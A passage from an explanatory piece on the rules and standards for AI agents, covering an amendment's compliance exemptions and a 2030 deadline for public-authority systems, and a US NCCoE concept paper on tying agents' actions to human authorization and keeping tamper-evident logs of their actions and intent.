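A system already in use before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly afterward. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The amendment also includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technology codes for the organizations that assess high-risk systems, but this creates no duty to record an agent's authority.

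Booth and colleagues wrote the US concept paper to collect comments, so it imposes no duties either. They ask how to connect agents' actions with human authorization, and how agents can log their actions and "intent" so that others can verify the logs and detect tampering. Knowing the intent would help assign blame, but even a tamper-proof log could only preserve T's own account of it.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a listing for a November conference talk. The NCCoE now takes feedback on a rolling basis. Its summary of the comments is not a standard, and the planned demonstration project would produce guidelines, not legal duties. The project's initial scope excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so Harbor's own purchasing agent would fit, but an unfamiliar freight company's agent probably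 wouldn't.
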